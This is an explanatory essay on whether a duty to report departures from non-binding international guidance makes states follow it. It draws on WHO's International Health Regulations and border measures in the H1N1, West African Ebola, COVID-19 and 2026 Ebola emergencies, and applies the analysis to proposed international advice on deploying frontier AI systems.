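# Non-binding international guidance on AI deployment, and whether a duty to report departures makes states follow it

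## What is non-binding guidance, and what does a reporting duty add to it?

Non-binding international guidance is advice from an international body that states have no legal duty to follow. Under some arrangements, however, a state that departs from the advice has a legal duty to tell the body what it has done and why. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, works this way during international health emergencies, and some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) take it as a model.

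During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Central Africa, for example, WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May and advised against closing borders, according to Business Standard's *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda*. Nine days later Canada announced that it would suspend the immigration documents of residents of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Uganda and South Sudan for 90 days. Even people who already held visas could not travel during the suspension, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada introduces temporary border measures* (2026). The International Health Regulations (IHR), WHO's 2005 rules on the international spread of disease, require a state that takes such a measure to inform WHO within 48 hours. The state must also supply the public health rationale and scientific information behind the measure,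 according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026).

### What binds a state and what does not

A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to obey. The IHR are binding on the states that have joined them. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* lists 196 states parties, and Palestine's accession in December 2025 brought the total to 197. The regulations are binding but not enforceable, since WHO cannot fine a government or reopen its border. Still, a state that ignores them has broken international law, and other governments can hold that against it. A state harmed by another's travel measures can also ask for consultations about them.

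A non-binding recommendation carries no such duty. In an emergency, WHO's Director-General issues temporary recommendations after hearing a committee of experts. *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi and colleagues, 2020) says countries may exercise their sovereignty in taking additional health measures. Such advice can still carry political weight. The AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, has no legal force, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes it as a political commitment by governments to make their best efforts.

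The duty to report has a different legal standing from the advice. It sits in the regulations themselves, so it binds, although the advice that sets it off does not. Take two invented states. One closes its border for a year against WHO's advice and sends WHO a full explanation the next morning. The other closes its border for a week, thinks better of it, and never writes. The state with the year-long closure has strayed much further from the advice, and it has met its duty to report. The state with the week-long closure has broken the law. (Whether either closure was itself lawful is a further question, since Article 43 of the regulations puts conditions on such measures.)

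Adherence here means that a state acts as the guidance recommends, for whatever reason. Departure means that it does more than the guidance recommends, less, or something different. Filing means sending the required report.

Canada's suspension did more than WHO advised. States can also do less than WHO advises, and those departures attract less attention. WHO's *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sets out the August recommendations for the DRC, which include investigating every alert within 24 hours and checking on each contact of a known case daily for 21 days. According to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), the country had reported over 12,000 cases by late November, and WHO described the security situation as a significant obstacle to containment. Health teams can't trace contacts in villages they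 can't reach safely, so the state falls short of the advice without anyone deciding to reject it.

States can also dispute whether they have departed from the guidance. In The Canadian Press' *Canada implements stricter travel, immigration measures in response to Ebola crisis* (2026), a Canadian immigration official called the May measures "definitely not a ban", only a pause in processing applications, but added that the government wanted to curb travel from the affected areas. Global News' *Are Ebola travel restrictions necessary?* (2026) reports that WHO had advised against "any restrictions on travel and/or trade" to the DRC or Uganda. That advice is broad enough to cover both a ban and a pause, but if the advice were vaguer, the distinction could determine whether a state thinks it owes a report.

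A public justification is also different from a filing, which goes to WHO and has to contain a health rationale with the science behind it. Canada openly cited precaution, WHO's own uncertainty about the number of infections, and the football World Cup it was about to co-host, which the health minister called the "key element". The government's announcement of 26 May does not mention a filing.

### Three ways to design the arrangement

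An international body that advises states can ask for no reports, for reports at fixed intervals, or for a report whenever a state departs from the advice. The third arrangement is a duty to explain, also called "comply or explain". The designs differ most in what the body should infer when a state doesn't report.

| Design | What a state must send | When | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | Nothing | Never | Nothing |
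| Advice with periodic reporting | An account of what it has done about the advice | On fixed dates, whether or not it has departed | The state has missed a report |
| Advice with a duty to explain | Notice of the departure, with reasons | Soon after each departure | The state has adhered, or has departed and kept quiet |

When an international body only gives advice, it learns what states did from the same public sources as everyone else. In May 2026 news reports covered states' responses to Ebola quite well. MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* listed the United States, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain among the states that had barred travellers, and reported that Uganda had closed its border with the DRC and that India and Kenya had stepped up screening. But Ebola border closures make the news, and governments announce them because travellers have to know.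 Most matters on which an international body might give advice are less visible. When the body does learn of a departure, it can only appeal to the government concerned. Ada Derana's *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported such an appeal at the end of May, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, asked states with travel bans or border closures to reconsider.

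Periodic reporting gives the body a fuller picture, because states that follow the guidance must report as well as those that don't, and because anyone can see who has missed the deadline. But the reports may come too late to influence a state's decisions. Canada announced its suspension in May. In July it went further and barred all foreign nationals who had been in the DRC in the previous 21 days, according to CityNews' *Ottawa to temporarily ban foreign nationals travelling from Congo over Ebola risk* (2026). In August it extended its measures until 28 September, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures* (2026). A yearly report could easily have arrived after all three decisions, when WHO could do no more than draw lessons.

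A duty to explain departures is quick to meet and requires nothing of a state that adheres. But each state decides for itself whether what it has done counts as a departure. If it fails to recognize a departure, or recognizes one and stays silent, its silence looks the same as adherence. A body can guard against this by also requiring periodic reports, or by having its own staff look for departures and write to the governments concerned. Either remedy adds work, and staff can find departures only if someone outside the government can see them.

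### Filing, adherence and influence

People who ask whether reporting produces compliance are usually asking three questions: whether states send the reports, whether they follow the advice, and whether they follow it because they would otherwise have to report. The word "compliance" does not distinguish between these, since a state can comply with a duty to report while disregarding the advice completely.

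An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Twenty states belong to a health body that advises them to keep their borders open during an outbreak and requires any state that closes its border to explain why. Eighteen states keep their borders open and two close them, so adherence is 90%, which seems like a success for the body.

Now suppose that someone could look inside the eighteen governments. Sixteen never considered closing, because they had no flights from the affected region or because they depended on tourists. One was about to close its border until its health ministry read the advice and found it persuasive. One wanted to close in spite of the advice, but its officials could not come up with a scientific rationale that they were willing to put their names to, and they dropped the plan. Without any advice, then, 16 of 20 states would have kept their borders open (80%).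 With advice alone, 17 would have (85%). With advice and a duty to explain, 18 did (90%). The effect of the duty is the difference between the last two figures:

effect of the duty = adherence with advice and duty − adherence with advice alone = 90% − 85% = 5 percentage points.

An outsider observes only the 90%. The 85% is a counterfactual, and estimating it requires comparing the same states before and after the duty began, comparing similar states with and without it, or finding records of what officials said to each other while they were deciding. The IHR make comparison between states unusually hard because nearly every state is a party, which leaves almost none without the duty. Where states can choose whether to accept a duty, the problem is that those that accept it may be the ones that meant to follow the advice anyway.

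Reports are a poor substitute for observing what states do, because a state can depart from the guidance without reporting it. Suppose that only one of the two states that closed their borders files a report. If the body counts reports as departures, it will put adherence at 95%. It would reach the same figure if ten states had closed their borders and only one had filed. For the same reason, a rise in reports from one outbreak to the next could mean that more states are departing, or that the same number are departing and more of them are reporting it.

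The duty also does not cover some departures. The 48-hour rule in the IHR covers measures that go beyond WHO's advice, so a state that does less than WHO recommends does not have to explain itself under the rule, however serious the shortfall. A count of filings under the rule would therefore miss these departures even if every government reported honestly.

A duty to explain departures can reduce how far a state departs from guidance, even if the state still doesn't follow it. Allison McGeer, an infectious diseases specialist in Toronto, told Global News that Canada's travel restrictions might have had some scientific justification if they had been specific about where travellers came from, since the outbreak was in one province of a very large country, far from the capital. A government that noticed this problem while writing its rationale might narrow its ban to that province. It would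 still be departing from the advice and would still have to report, so a table of which states adhered would show no effect, although thousands of people could travel who otherwise could not. Evidence about influence therefore has to cover how far states depart from guidance, as well as whether they do.

### Frontier AI, deployment and the case for outside advice

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that qualifies this year may not qualify next year. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and drafting a contract. A system that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose.

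Deployment means making an AI system available for use. A developer deploys a system when it launches a product to the public, but also when it gives access to a few selected customers or has its own staff use the system inside the company. Guidance on deployment might recommend that outside experts test a system before release, that only certain customers have access at first, or that the developer withdraw the system after an accident.

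A government might want such advice from an international body because people in other countries can use a system after its release, or be harmed by others' use of it. Their own governments have no authority over the developer and may have no staff able to examine the system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the inability of individual countries to manage transnational crises among the gaps in AI governance, and offers the emergency committee under the IHR as a model for a joint response. The responses it proposes include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. WHO's committee advises the Director-General, who advises states, and has no comparable power. A similar body for AI could recommend a halt, but a government with authority over the developer would have to order it.

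The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides shared evidence on AI but does not endorse any policy. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert panel, which gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy either. A minister who reads the report still has to work out what to do about the next AI release, whereas a recommendation would propose a response.

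The appeal of non-binding guidance is less obvious for a host state, meaning a state with legal authority over a frontier developer, because it can already regulate the company and may have better information than any international body. It might still value a second opinion from people with no stake in the company's success. It might also find restraint easier to defend at home if other host states received the same advice, though that argument is weaker if the others seem unlikely to follow it.

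Advice can also be revised faster than binding rules, which is useful in a field that moves quickly. WHO issued its first temporary recommendations on the 2026 Ebola outbreak on 22 May, replaced them after the committee met on 18 August, and updated them again on 25 November. States negotiated the latest amendments to the binding regulations for two years before adopting them in June 2024, and the amendments came into force in September 2025. If an international rule on releasing AI systems took as long, it could be out of date before it took effect.

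AI differs from the health model in that companies deploy the systems, while decisions such as closing borders belong to governments. If a body advises that no developer should release a certain kind of system before an outside test, a host state can adhere by passing a law, by pressing the company privately, or by doing nothing while the company arranges the test for its own reasons. In that last case the state would adhere fully, but neither the advice nor the duty to explain would have contributed.

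## How could advice without legal force, or a duty to explain, change what a state does?

Advice from an international body can influence a government by changing what its officials believe or how other people will react to their decision. A duty to explain requires someone in the government to write a report for those people to read. Each mechanism depends on conditions that many states and many kinds of advice don't meet.

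### Information and coordination

A health ministry with few epidemiologists can't easily work out whether closing a border would slow an outbreak. If WHO's experts have studied the question, the ministry may follow their advice because it finds the advice convincing, without anyone having to monitor or punish it. This works when officials lack the information, trust the body that supplies it, and want to decide on the merits. A minister who wants to close the border to calm voters may do so even while believing everything WHO says about transmission.

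*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a case in which scientific agreement came before binding limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more of states than cooperation on research and policy. Over the next two years, scientists came to agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, were destroying the layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by then. This sequence fits the idea that science changed what governments wanted, but it isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the science from that of other causes, such as a fall in the price of substitutes.

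Advice can also help when states mainly need to make the same choice as each other. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010), a study of non-binding international commitments, gives the example of the Olympic Games. Several countries may want to host, but once the International Olympic Committee has picked a city, none of the others gains by staging rival games. The choice is a focal point, an option that everyone expects everyone else to follow, and it holds without enforcement as long as no state later has a reason to deviate. Advice on the format of a vaccination certificate would probably meet that condition. Advice to keep borders open would not, since a government may want its own border closed whatever its neighbours do. By the same reasoning, advice on a common format for AI test results looks more likely to hold without enforcement than advice to delay a profitable release.

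### Reputation

When a state breaks a promise, other states have less reason to believe its next one, and it may have to concede more to get the same agreement. Guzman and Meyer argue that this gives states a reason to keep even non-binding promises, though a weaker reason than they have for keeping treaties. The incentive depends on other states finding out about the breach.

Under the IHR, concern for reputation gives states a more direct reason to report departures from WHO's advice than to follow it, because they promised only to report. But reputation can also encourage them to follow the advice indirectly. Guzman and Meyer point out that an international organisation's non-binding standards can shape what states expect a vague binding rule to require. If governments come to treat WHO's advice as the test of whether a border measure is justified, a departure will start to look like a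 breach of the regulations.

It is hard to tell how much states care about their reputations. Guzman and Meyer concede that even a total loss of reputation may not deter a violation, and Brewster, a legal scholar, questions the weight Guzman gives to reputation as a cause of compliance. Scholars also disagree about whether a reputation belongs to the state or to the government of the day. If it belongs to the state, a minister who expects to lose the next election may leave the damage to a successor.

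### Pressure at home

A report can also matter to people inside the country. Creamer and Simmons, in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, propose that reports to international bodies give domestic groups information with which to press for better compliance. As Creamer and Simmons note, the idea already had supporters in the early 1980s, when states were discussing the Convention Against Torture. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, add that reporting can work through learning, the socialization of elites and the development of law. (Their statistical evidence comes from periodic human rights reports, which differ from notices of departure.)

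Domestic pressure helps only if someone who wants the government to follow the advice can see the report and influence the government. A campaign group cannot use a report that reaches only the international body. The strongest groups may also oppose following the advice. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, attribute most violations of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, to domestic industries that wanted protection from imports. During an outbreak, publicity about a border closure may win a government votes.

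Courts can't enforce advice because it isn't a legal rule, but they may be able to enforce the duty to report, since treaties become part of domestic law in the United States and many other countries. Someone stranded by a travel ban could then argue that the government never sent the notice the treaty required. Judges can also use a non-binding text to interpret a binding one. American courts routinely consult congressional committee reports, which are not law, to interpret statutes, and a judge deciding whether a quarantine was reasonable could consult WHO's advice in a similar way. Either route requires a person with the right to sue and a court willing to question the government during an emergency.

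### Having to write the reasons down

Drafting a justification can change a decision before anyone outside the government reads it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, lawyers at the US State Department argued that force would be lawful only if the Organization of American States approved it. Chayes and Chayes think this argument contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, although they think it would be foolish to claim that it settled his choice. If so, the need for a defensible reason influenced how the United States acted but did not stop the country from acting.

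Reasons constrain a government less when it writes them only for itself. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, but Congress insisted that it follow a strict reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked every planned test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the administration applied these rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests under the same rules.

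States find it harder to evade a rule when outsiders can check and challenge their reasons. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and said it was for tracking objects in space. American officials disputed this for years, until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes present the case as a success for demanding reasons and testing them until no excuse is left. But the United States had also tied the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, which gave the Soviet government another reason to concede.

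### Ports, banks and trading partners

Sometimes a state or company changes its behaviour because a third party won't deal with it otherwise. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to monitor and crews often ignored the limits. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast-water tanks, which an inspector can check in harbour. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Downs and colleagues cite an estimate that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Almost all tankers came to comply with the equipment rule.

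Trading partners can exert the same kind of pressure on a state whose departure is lawful. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory, but any state could opt out by entering a reservation. Japan, a major importer, had that right, but Chayes and Chayes report that it gave way after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other parties threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan's legal position was similar to that of a state facing non-binding advice, because it was free not to follow the ban.

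Third parties can pressure a state to follow guidance only if they can see when it departs from the guidance, have something the state wants, and have a reason to withhold it. Banks and investors may have such a reason if a departure is a sign that lending to the country has become riskier. Few trading partners will punish a border closure that they might soon want to copy.

### Do states fail to comply, or choose not to?

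How much non-binding advice or a duty to explain can help depends on why states depart from guidance. In a review of theories of compliance, Simmons observes that even some prominent sceptics would admit that compliance with international law is fairly widespread. Scholars disagree about why states comply and what to do when they don't.

Chayes and Chayes set out what became known as the managerial view. They assume that states generally tend to keep their commitments, but acknowledge that nobody can verify this across all of international law. Governments negotiate treaties with their own interests in mind, and officials with limited time find it easier to follow an existing rule than to recalculate its merits. When a state falls short, it is usually because the text was ambiguous, the state lacked the capacity to comply, or the change needed more time. The remedies are better ways to settle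 disputes about meaning, technical and financial help, and enough openness for others to ask questions.

One of their examples concerns reporting itself. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the parties had fully met the requirement to report their yearly CFC consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the data without assistance, so threatening them would have achieved little. On this view, a state may fail to report because it has too few statisticians, and a report that does arrive helps the international body see what help the state needs.

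Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that it means much. They describe a school board member who finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore focus on a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating.

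In one example, two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the deal for a time. The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. In this example, the threat of only two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster with deeper cuts than the benefits of keeping the deal.

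Chayes and Chayes argue that the tanker case shows the value of a rule that is easy to check. Downs and colleagues reply that checking worked because ports could then detain the ship, and that openness in general matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. They also cite economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol largely recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That would make the treaty shallow, but it would not explain why polluters were willing. New scientific information could be part of the reason.

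Neither side has a clean test. Downs and colleagues point out that enforcement grew stronger as trade rules became more demanding, but governments negotiated both changes together, so the pattern doesn't show what stronger enforcement achieved by itself. Some deep arms treaties had few provisions for enforcement, which they attribute to the collapse of the Soviet system. That explanation fits the treaty on intermediate-range missiles less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Incapacity can't explain the Japanese and Italian cruisers that exceeded their announced size by 20% under the naval treaty of the 1920s. States break rules both by choice and because they can't comply, and the balance probably varies with how much a rule demands.

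The warning about depth also applies to non-binding advice, though Guzman and Meyer expect states to accept more demanding terms when a commitment doesn't bind them. A body that gives ambitious advice might therefore see low adherence and still change more conduct than a body whose undemanding advice is always followed.

### A model of the choice

A small model illustrates how a duty to explain could change the decision of a government that can follow the advice but would gain by departing from it. The model uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

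Departing from the advice brings the government a benefit b. If the government says nothing, others find out with probability q, and the resulting criticism and lost goodwill cost it r. Its expected cost without any duty to report is therefore q × r. Under a duty to explain, the government can depart in two ways:

cost of departing silently = q × r + s

cost of departing and filing = r × (1 − j) + k

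Here s is the expected penalty for failing to report, and k is the cost of preparing and sending a report. Reporting a departure ensures that others know about it, but if they accept the explanation, the loss r falls by a share j. The government departs if b is larger than its total loss from reporting or from not reporting, whichever is smaller.

Let r = 8, q = 0.5 and k = 1 throughout.

| Arrangement | b | Cost of silence | Cost of filing | What the government does |
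|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 5 | 4 | – | Departs |
| Duty, j = 0, s = 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Departs silently |
| Duty, j = 0, s = 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Follows the advice |
| Duty, j = 0.75, s = 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Departs and files |
| No duty | 3.5 | 4 | – | Follows the advice |
| Duty, j = 0.75, s = 0 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | Departs and files |

When b is 5, a duty to explain changes nothing if silence carries no penalty and a good explanation earns no credit. Filing would make a possible embarrassment certain and add paperwork, so the government departs from the advice without reporting it. If silence carries a penalty of 3, the government follows the advice. The penalty applies only to the failure to report, but it means the government would lose more by departing silently than it would gain from the departure, and it would lose even more by filing.

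When others accept explanations readily (j = 0.75), the government with b = 5 still departs from the advice but now files an explanation. The international body gains information but no adherence. Adding the penalty of 3 for silence doesn't change this, because the government still loses only 3 by filing. Once accepted explanations remove more than half the loss from being known to depart, no penalty for silence can make this government follow the advice.

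The bottom two rows show the unwelcome result that a duty to explain can lead a government to depart from advice it would otherwise follow, by giving it a respectable way to depart. Without the duty, a government with b = 3.5 follows the advice because it would lose 4 by departing. With the duty and a receptive audience, it would lose only 3, so it departs. The same happens to any government whose benefit lies between 3 and 4. Governments with more to gain would have departed anyway, and those with less still follow the advice.

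It would be hard to remove this effect without also losing reports. A note in Creamer and Simmons cites research on law enforcement in which people report their own wrongdoing when they expect gentler treatment than if someone else uncovers it. In the model, with no penalty for silence, j has to exceed 0.625 before a government is better off filing than staying silent. The leniency that persuades departing governments to report therefore also tempts some others to depart. A penalty for silence can replace part of the leniency, but it has to be large when departures are hard to detect. If the penalty falls only on governments that others catch, an expected penalty of 3 requires an actual penalty of 6 when the chance of detection is one half, and 30 when it is one in ten.

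Whether the extra departures do harm depends on which explanations reviewers accept. Chayes and Chayes note that when other states accept a state's defence of its conduct, there has strictly been no violation. If reviewers accept only sound reasons, the duty frees states from advice that doesn't suit their circumstances, but if they accept anything in the proper format, any state can depart from the advice. The model also assumes that a government gets credit for its reasons only by filing them. Canada defended its 2026 travel measures in public. Where governments can win acceptance that way, they already get most of the benefit of explaining, so a duty to explain adds less temptation to depart.

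Lack of capacity raises k, the burden of reporting. Suppose a ministry has so few staff that k is 3 instead of 1. With j = 0.75 and s = 0, a government that departs then loses 5 if it reports and 4 if it stays silent, so a government with b = 5 departs without reporting. Help with paperwork would bring k back down to 1 and lead the government to report, as the managerial view would predict. The government would still depart, because the help doesn't reduce what it gains from departing.

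## Did states follow WHO's advice in health emergencies?

In the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, most states followed WHO's advice on travel and trade, while between 23% and 31% did more than WHO advised. In the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly all states did more than WHO advised. Researchers looked for border measures themselves, so their figures don't depend on what governments reported to WHO. But the figures leave out states that did less than WHO advised, for instance by neglecting to trace contacts.

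### Influenza in 2009

WHO declared the H1N1 influenza outbreak an international emergency on 26 April 2009 and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, Worsnop (2016) recorded how each of WHO's 193 member states responded, using WHO's situation reports and the World Trade Organization's database of trade measures. When only one of these sources listed a state, she checked the listing against American government reports and diplomatic cables. She found that 47 states (24%) had a border measure in force on or after 27 April.

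Of the 47 states that departed from WHO's advice on swine flu in 2009, 42 had banned imports of live animals, pork or other meat. The name "swine flu" had encouraged a mistaken belief that people could catch the disease from pork. Only six states, including China, which also banned pork, took measures against travellers. Singapore restricted visas for Mexicans, while Argentina, Cuba, China, Peru and Vietnam cancelled flights or introduced screening that WHO had not called for. The often repeated figure of a quarter of states departing from WHO's advice therefore mostly reflects import bans, and 97% of members followed its travel advice.

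The count also gives a harsh measure the same weight as one with no effect. Jordan departed from the advice by announcing a ban on fresh American pork, but this stopped no trade because the little American pork it imported was all frozen or heat-treated, which the ban did not cover. According to Worsnop, an official in Jordan's agriculture ministry called the ban a precaution and cited "public pressure and fear".

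### Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16

When WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an emergency on 8 August 2014, it advised against any general ban on international travel or trade. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, tried to find out how each of the 196 parties to the IHR treated foreigners arriving from the worst-affected countries. Between 9 March and 8 April 2015 they opened 20 to 100 Google results for each state, stopping once they found an official page with its travel rules. If they found none, they used travel and news sites, and they wrote to an embassy when official information was missing or contradictory. They got usable data on 187 states, about two-thirds of it mainly from government websites.

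Of these states, 58 (31%) imposed substantial restrictions. Forty-three (23%) refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission. Of the other 15 (8%), eight demanded a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and Kazakhstan turned away citizens of the affected countries while admitting other foreigners who had worked there.

The entry bans clustered by region. Rhymer and Speare found them in 18 of the 44 African countries with data and 15 of the 35 countries in the Americas, but Romania was the only one of 53 countries in WHO's European region to have one. Distance from the outbreak can't explain this, since nine of the 15 countries with bans in the Americas were Caribbean island states.

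The search also came seven months after the declaration, when some governments had already relaxed their rules. Worsnop's *Provoking Barriers* (2017) instead counted every state that imposed a barrier at any time between March 2014 and January 2015, and found 44 out of 194. It left out states that only quarantined travellers. WHO put the number at 47 but told Worsnop it did not plan to publish the list, so nobody outside WHO can check whether the two totals refer to the same states.

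The adherence rate depends heavily on whether border screening counts as a departure from WHO's advice. Of the 144 states that let travellers in, 85 screened for Ebola at the border, although WHO had not recommended screening on arrival. Rhymer and Speare don't treat this as a departure. They describe France, which took the temperature of passengers on direct flights from affected countries, as having fully adopted the advice. If screening did count, at least 70 more states would count as departing, and adherence would fall from 69% to no more than 32%.

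### COVID-19

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020 and again advised against restricting travel or trade. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) records 11,431 travel measures that governments took in 2020. The data came from a WHO database that combined several trackers of government policy. Trained coders checked the entries, split those that covered more than one kind of measure, and added other measures they came across in the sources.

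That total is far larger than the number of departures. It includes measures by territories such as Hong Kong, covers health screening and travel warnings, and counts a measure again each time a government extended, tightened or lifted it. Counting each jurisdiction once for each type of measure leaves 2,164. Most of the information came from the media, which probably missed some measures in small countries.

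In Grépin and colleagues' data, over 60% of WHO's members had adopted some travel measure before the declaration, and all of them had by 18 March. Other researchers give much lower figures. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* reports that 96 countries had imposed some kind of border measure by 3 April. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. WHO requires states to justify only measures that significantly interfere with international traffic, which a temperature check or a travel warning normally doesn't. Counting only those measures will give a much lower figure than counting every measure.

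Grépin and colleagues' own data show that the share of states departing from WHO's advice depends heavily on what counts as a departure. Just over two-thirds of the states that had acted by 30 January, or a little over 40% of all members, had gone beyond health screening. Only six had fully closed a land, sea or air border before WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, but about 56% had done so by the end of the year. On any of these definitions, states departed from the original advice far more widely by the end of 2020 than in 2009 or 2014.

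### Ebola in 2026

In WHO's first advice on the 2026 Ebola outbreak, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), issued on 17 May, the Director-General told states not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, and said such measures "have no basis in science". In the milder formal recommendations of 22 May, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), WHO said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry at that time.

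The United States announced a 30-day ban on visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on 18 May, between the two statements, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). WHO had named only the DRC and Uganda as places where the disease was occurring. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, said the ban would reduce the chance of cases reaching the country and give officials time to assess the threat. The ban initially exempted permanent residents, but four days later the CDC extended it to those who had been in the three countries in the previous 21 days.

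By 1 June, Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) listed entry bans by five states: the United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain. Thailand required at least 21 days of quarantine, which Rhymer and Speare would have counted as a substantial restriction. That makes at least six departures in the first two weeks. Uganda's closure of its border with the DRC is harder to classify, because the May recommendations include the sentence about refusing entry for neighbouring states and all others, but not for the two affected countries.

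In 2014 about 20 states imposed barriers in the two weeks after the declaration. The figure for 2026 is lower, but it comes from a news agency's list of announcements, which is likely to miss states that a researcher checking every country would find, so it may not mean that governments have become more restrained. The list also stops in early June, and some governments later changed their measures, as Canada did in July.

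It is less clear whether the United States owed WHO an explanation for departing from its advice. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR in 2025, so those amendments did not bind it. Lawyers can argue either way about whether the older text still applied, because the United States had become a party to it as a WHO member and left WHO in January 2026. If the older text did apply, the United States had the same duty as Canada to justify its ban within 48 hours. Otherwise, the IHR did not require it to follow the advice or explain itself.

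The counts for the four emergencies differ as much by definition as by year:

| Emergency and period | What counts as a departure | States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, from April 2009 | Any travel or trade barrier | 47 of 193 | 24% |
| H1N1, from April 2009 | Measures against travellers only | 6 of 193 | 3% |
| Ebola, March 2014 to January 2015 | Barriers other than quarantine alone | 44 of 194 | 23% |
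| Ebola, March to April 2015 | Entry ban | 43 of 187 | 23% |
| Ebola, March to April 2015 | Entry ban or other substantial restriction | 58 of 187 | 31% |
| COVID-19, by 30 January 2020 | Any travel measure | – | Over 60% |
| COVID-19, by 18 March 2020 | Any travel measure | 194 of 194 | 100% |
| COVID-19, by end of 2020 | Full closure of a land, sea or air border | – | About 56% |
| Ebola, to 1 June 2026 | Entry ban or compulsory quarantine in a news list | At least 6 | Unknown |

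### Why some governments depart

Leaving a border open takes no special staff or equipment, so lack of capacity, the managerial explanation for non-compliance, can't account for these departures by itself. Worsnop argues that governments use barriers as political cover, so that ministers can say they tried to stop the disease if it gets in anyway. This cover should be most valuable to governments that depend on voters and doubt that their health systems could handle an outbreak.

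Worsnop tested the idea on the 2009 data. She treated the 86 states that could diagnose influenza A before the pandemic as having strong health systems, and the 107 that could not as having weak ones. She measured democracy on a standard scale from −10 to 10. Democracy alone did not predict whether a state would impose barriers. But among states scoring 7 for democracy, those with weak health systems were 28 percentage points more likely to do so than those with strong ones. In her model, El Salvador, which had a weak system, had a 38% chance of imposing barriers, while Colombia, which had a strong one, had a 10% chance. Democracies with weak health systems also acted faster, which she takes as a sign that governments were anticipating public fear instead of responding to it.

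Fear of retaliation seems to have made little difference. Most of the 2009 barriers targeted the United States, which had one of the highest numbers of cases, yet states that relied on American trade were no less likely to impose them. The United States pressed governments to lift their pork bans, but Worsnop found no evidence that it punished any that refused.

The pattern from 2009 may not hold in other emergencies. During the West African outbreak, 10 of 55 high-income countries banned entry, including Australia and Canada, and so did 8 of the 43 low-income countries with data. These shares are nearly equal. In 2026 the United States and Canada, both rich democracies, were among the first to act. Their governments may have wanted political cover too, but a weak health system was clearly not a precondition. (Income is only a rough guide to Worsnop's variables, so these figures don't refute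 her result for 2009.)

Lack of capacity may affect which measures a government chooses. Almost 80% of low-income countries fully closed a border at some point in 2020, compared with about 40% of high-income countries. Low-income countries were also slower to introduce testing. Grépin and colleagues suggest that some may have closed their borders as a last resort because they lacked the resources for more targeted measures.

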